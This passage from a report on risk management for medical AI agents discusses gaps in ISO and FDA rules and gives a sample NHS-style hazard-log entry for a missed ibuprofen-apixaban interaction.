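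Immature methods justify omitting numerical limits more than they justify omitting a list of hazards. NSF observes that ISO/TS 24971-2 mostly identifies what can go wrong and seldom specifies how to measure it. A similar table for language models could have listed three failures that researchers have documented: an agent may invent a drug fact, miss an exception or fail to ask about non-prescription medicines. Listing them would not have required an agreed hallucination rate. The table would become outdated, and international standards are slow to revise, but an incomplete list seems more useful to a small developer than none.

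The gap is widest where a rule excludes an agent and no other specific duty applies. A device maker still has ISO 14971 to follow, and an NHS clinic still needs a hazard log. But a US developer whose agent meets the FDA's four criteria for exclusion has no obligation under device law to keep a risk file, even if the agent recommends chemotherapy.

### What a developer can use now

A developer can follow the ISO 14971 process voluntarily and take a starting list of hazards from the AAMI or ISO guide. That material is still useful despite the exclusion of language models, because overtrust and poor data affect them too. The developer then has to go through the seven classes for each task the agent performs and add the failures that the guides don't cover in enough detail.

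The NHS hazard log is a convenient format. For the medication-review agent, one entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Ibuprofen, for a patient on apixaban |
| Failure mode | The agent gives no warning |
| Cause | The record doesn't list medicines that the patient buys |
| Harm | Serious bleeding |
| Control | Staff ask every patient on a blood thinner about painkillers before the review |
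| Evidence | Share of patients asked, from a monthly audit |
| Residual risk | A patient forgets a cold remedy that contains ibuprofen |
| Owner | The clinic's clinical safety officer |
| Reopen the entry when | The model, guideline or intake questions change |

SIST's copy of the final draft of the ISO guide also recommends, for any model, setting the standard for acceptable performance before testing, because people who have seen the results may choose one that the device happens to meet. NSF adds that the plan should specify when to retrain a model, when to return to an earlier version and how often to check for declining performance. A developer that rents a language model may not control its updates, so it should also rerun its tests on a schedule.

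Developers can use the FDA's recommendations for Criterion 4 to design the doctor's screen, even outside the United States. The screen would show which records the agent read, which guideline and edition it applied, how the patient's facts match the guideline's conditions, and what information was missing. In the ibuprofen case, the line "no information on non-prescription medicines" would give the doctor a reason to ask about them.
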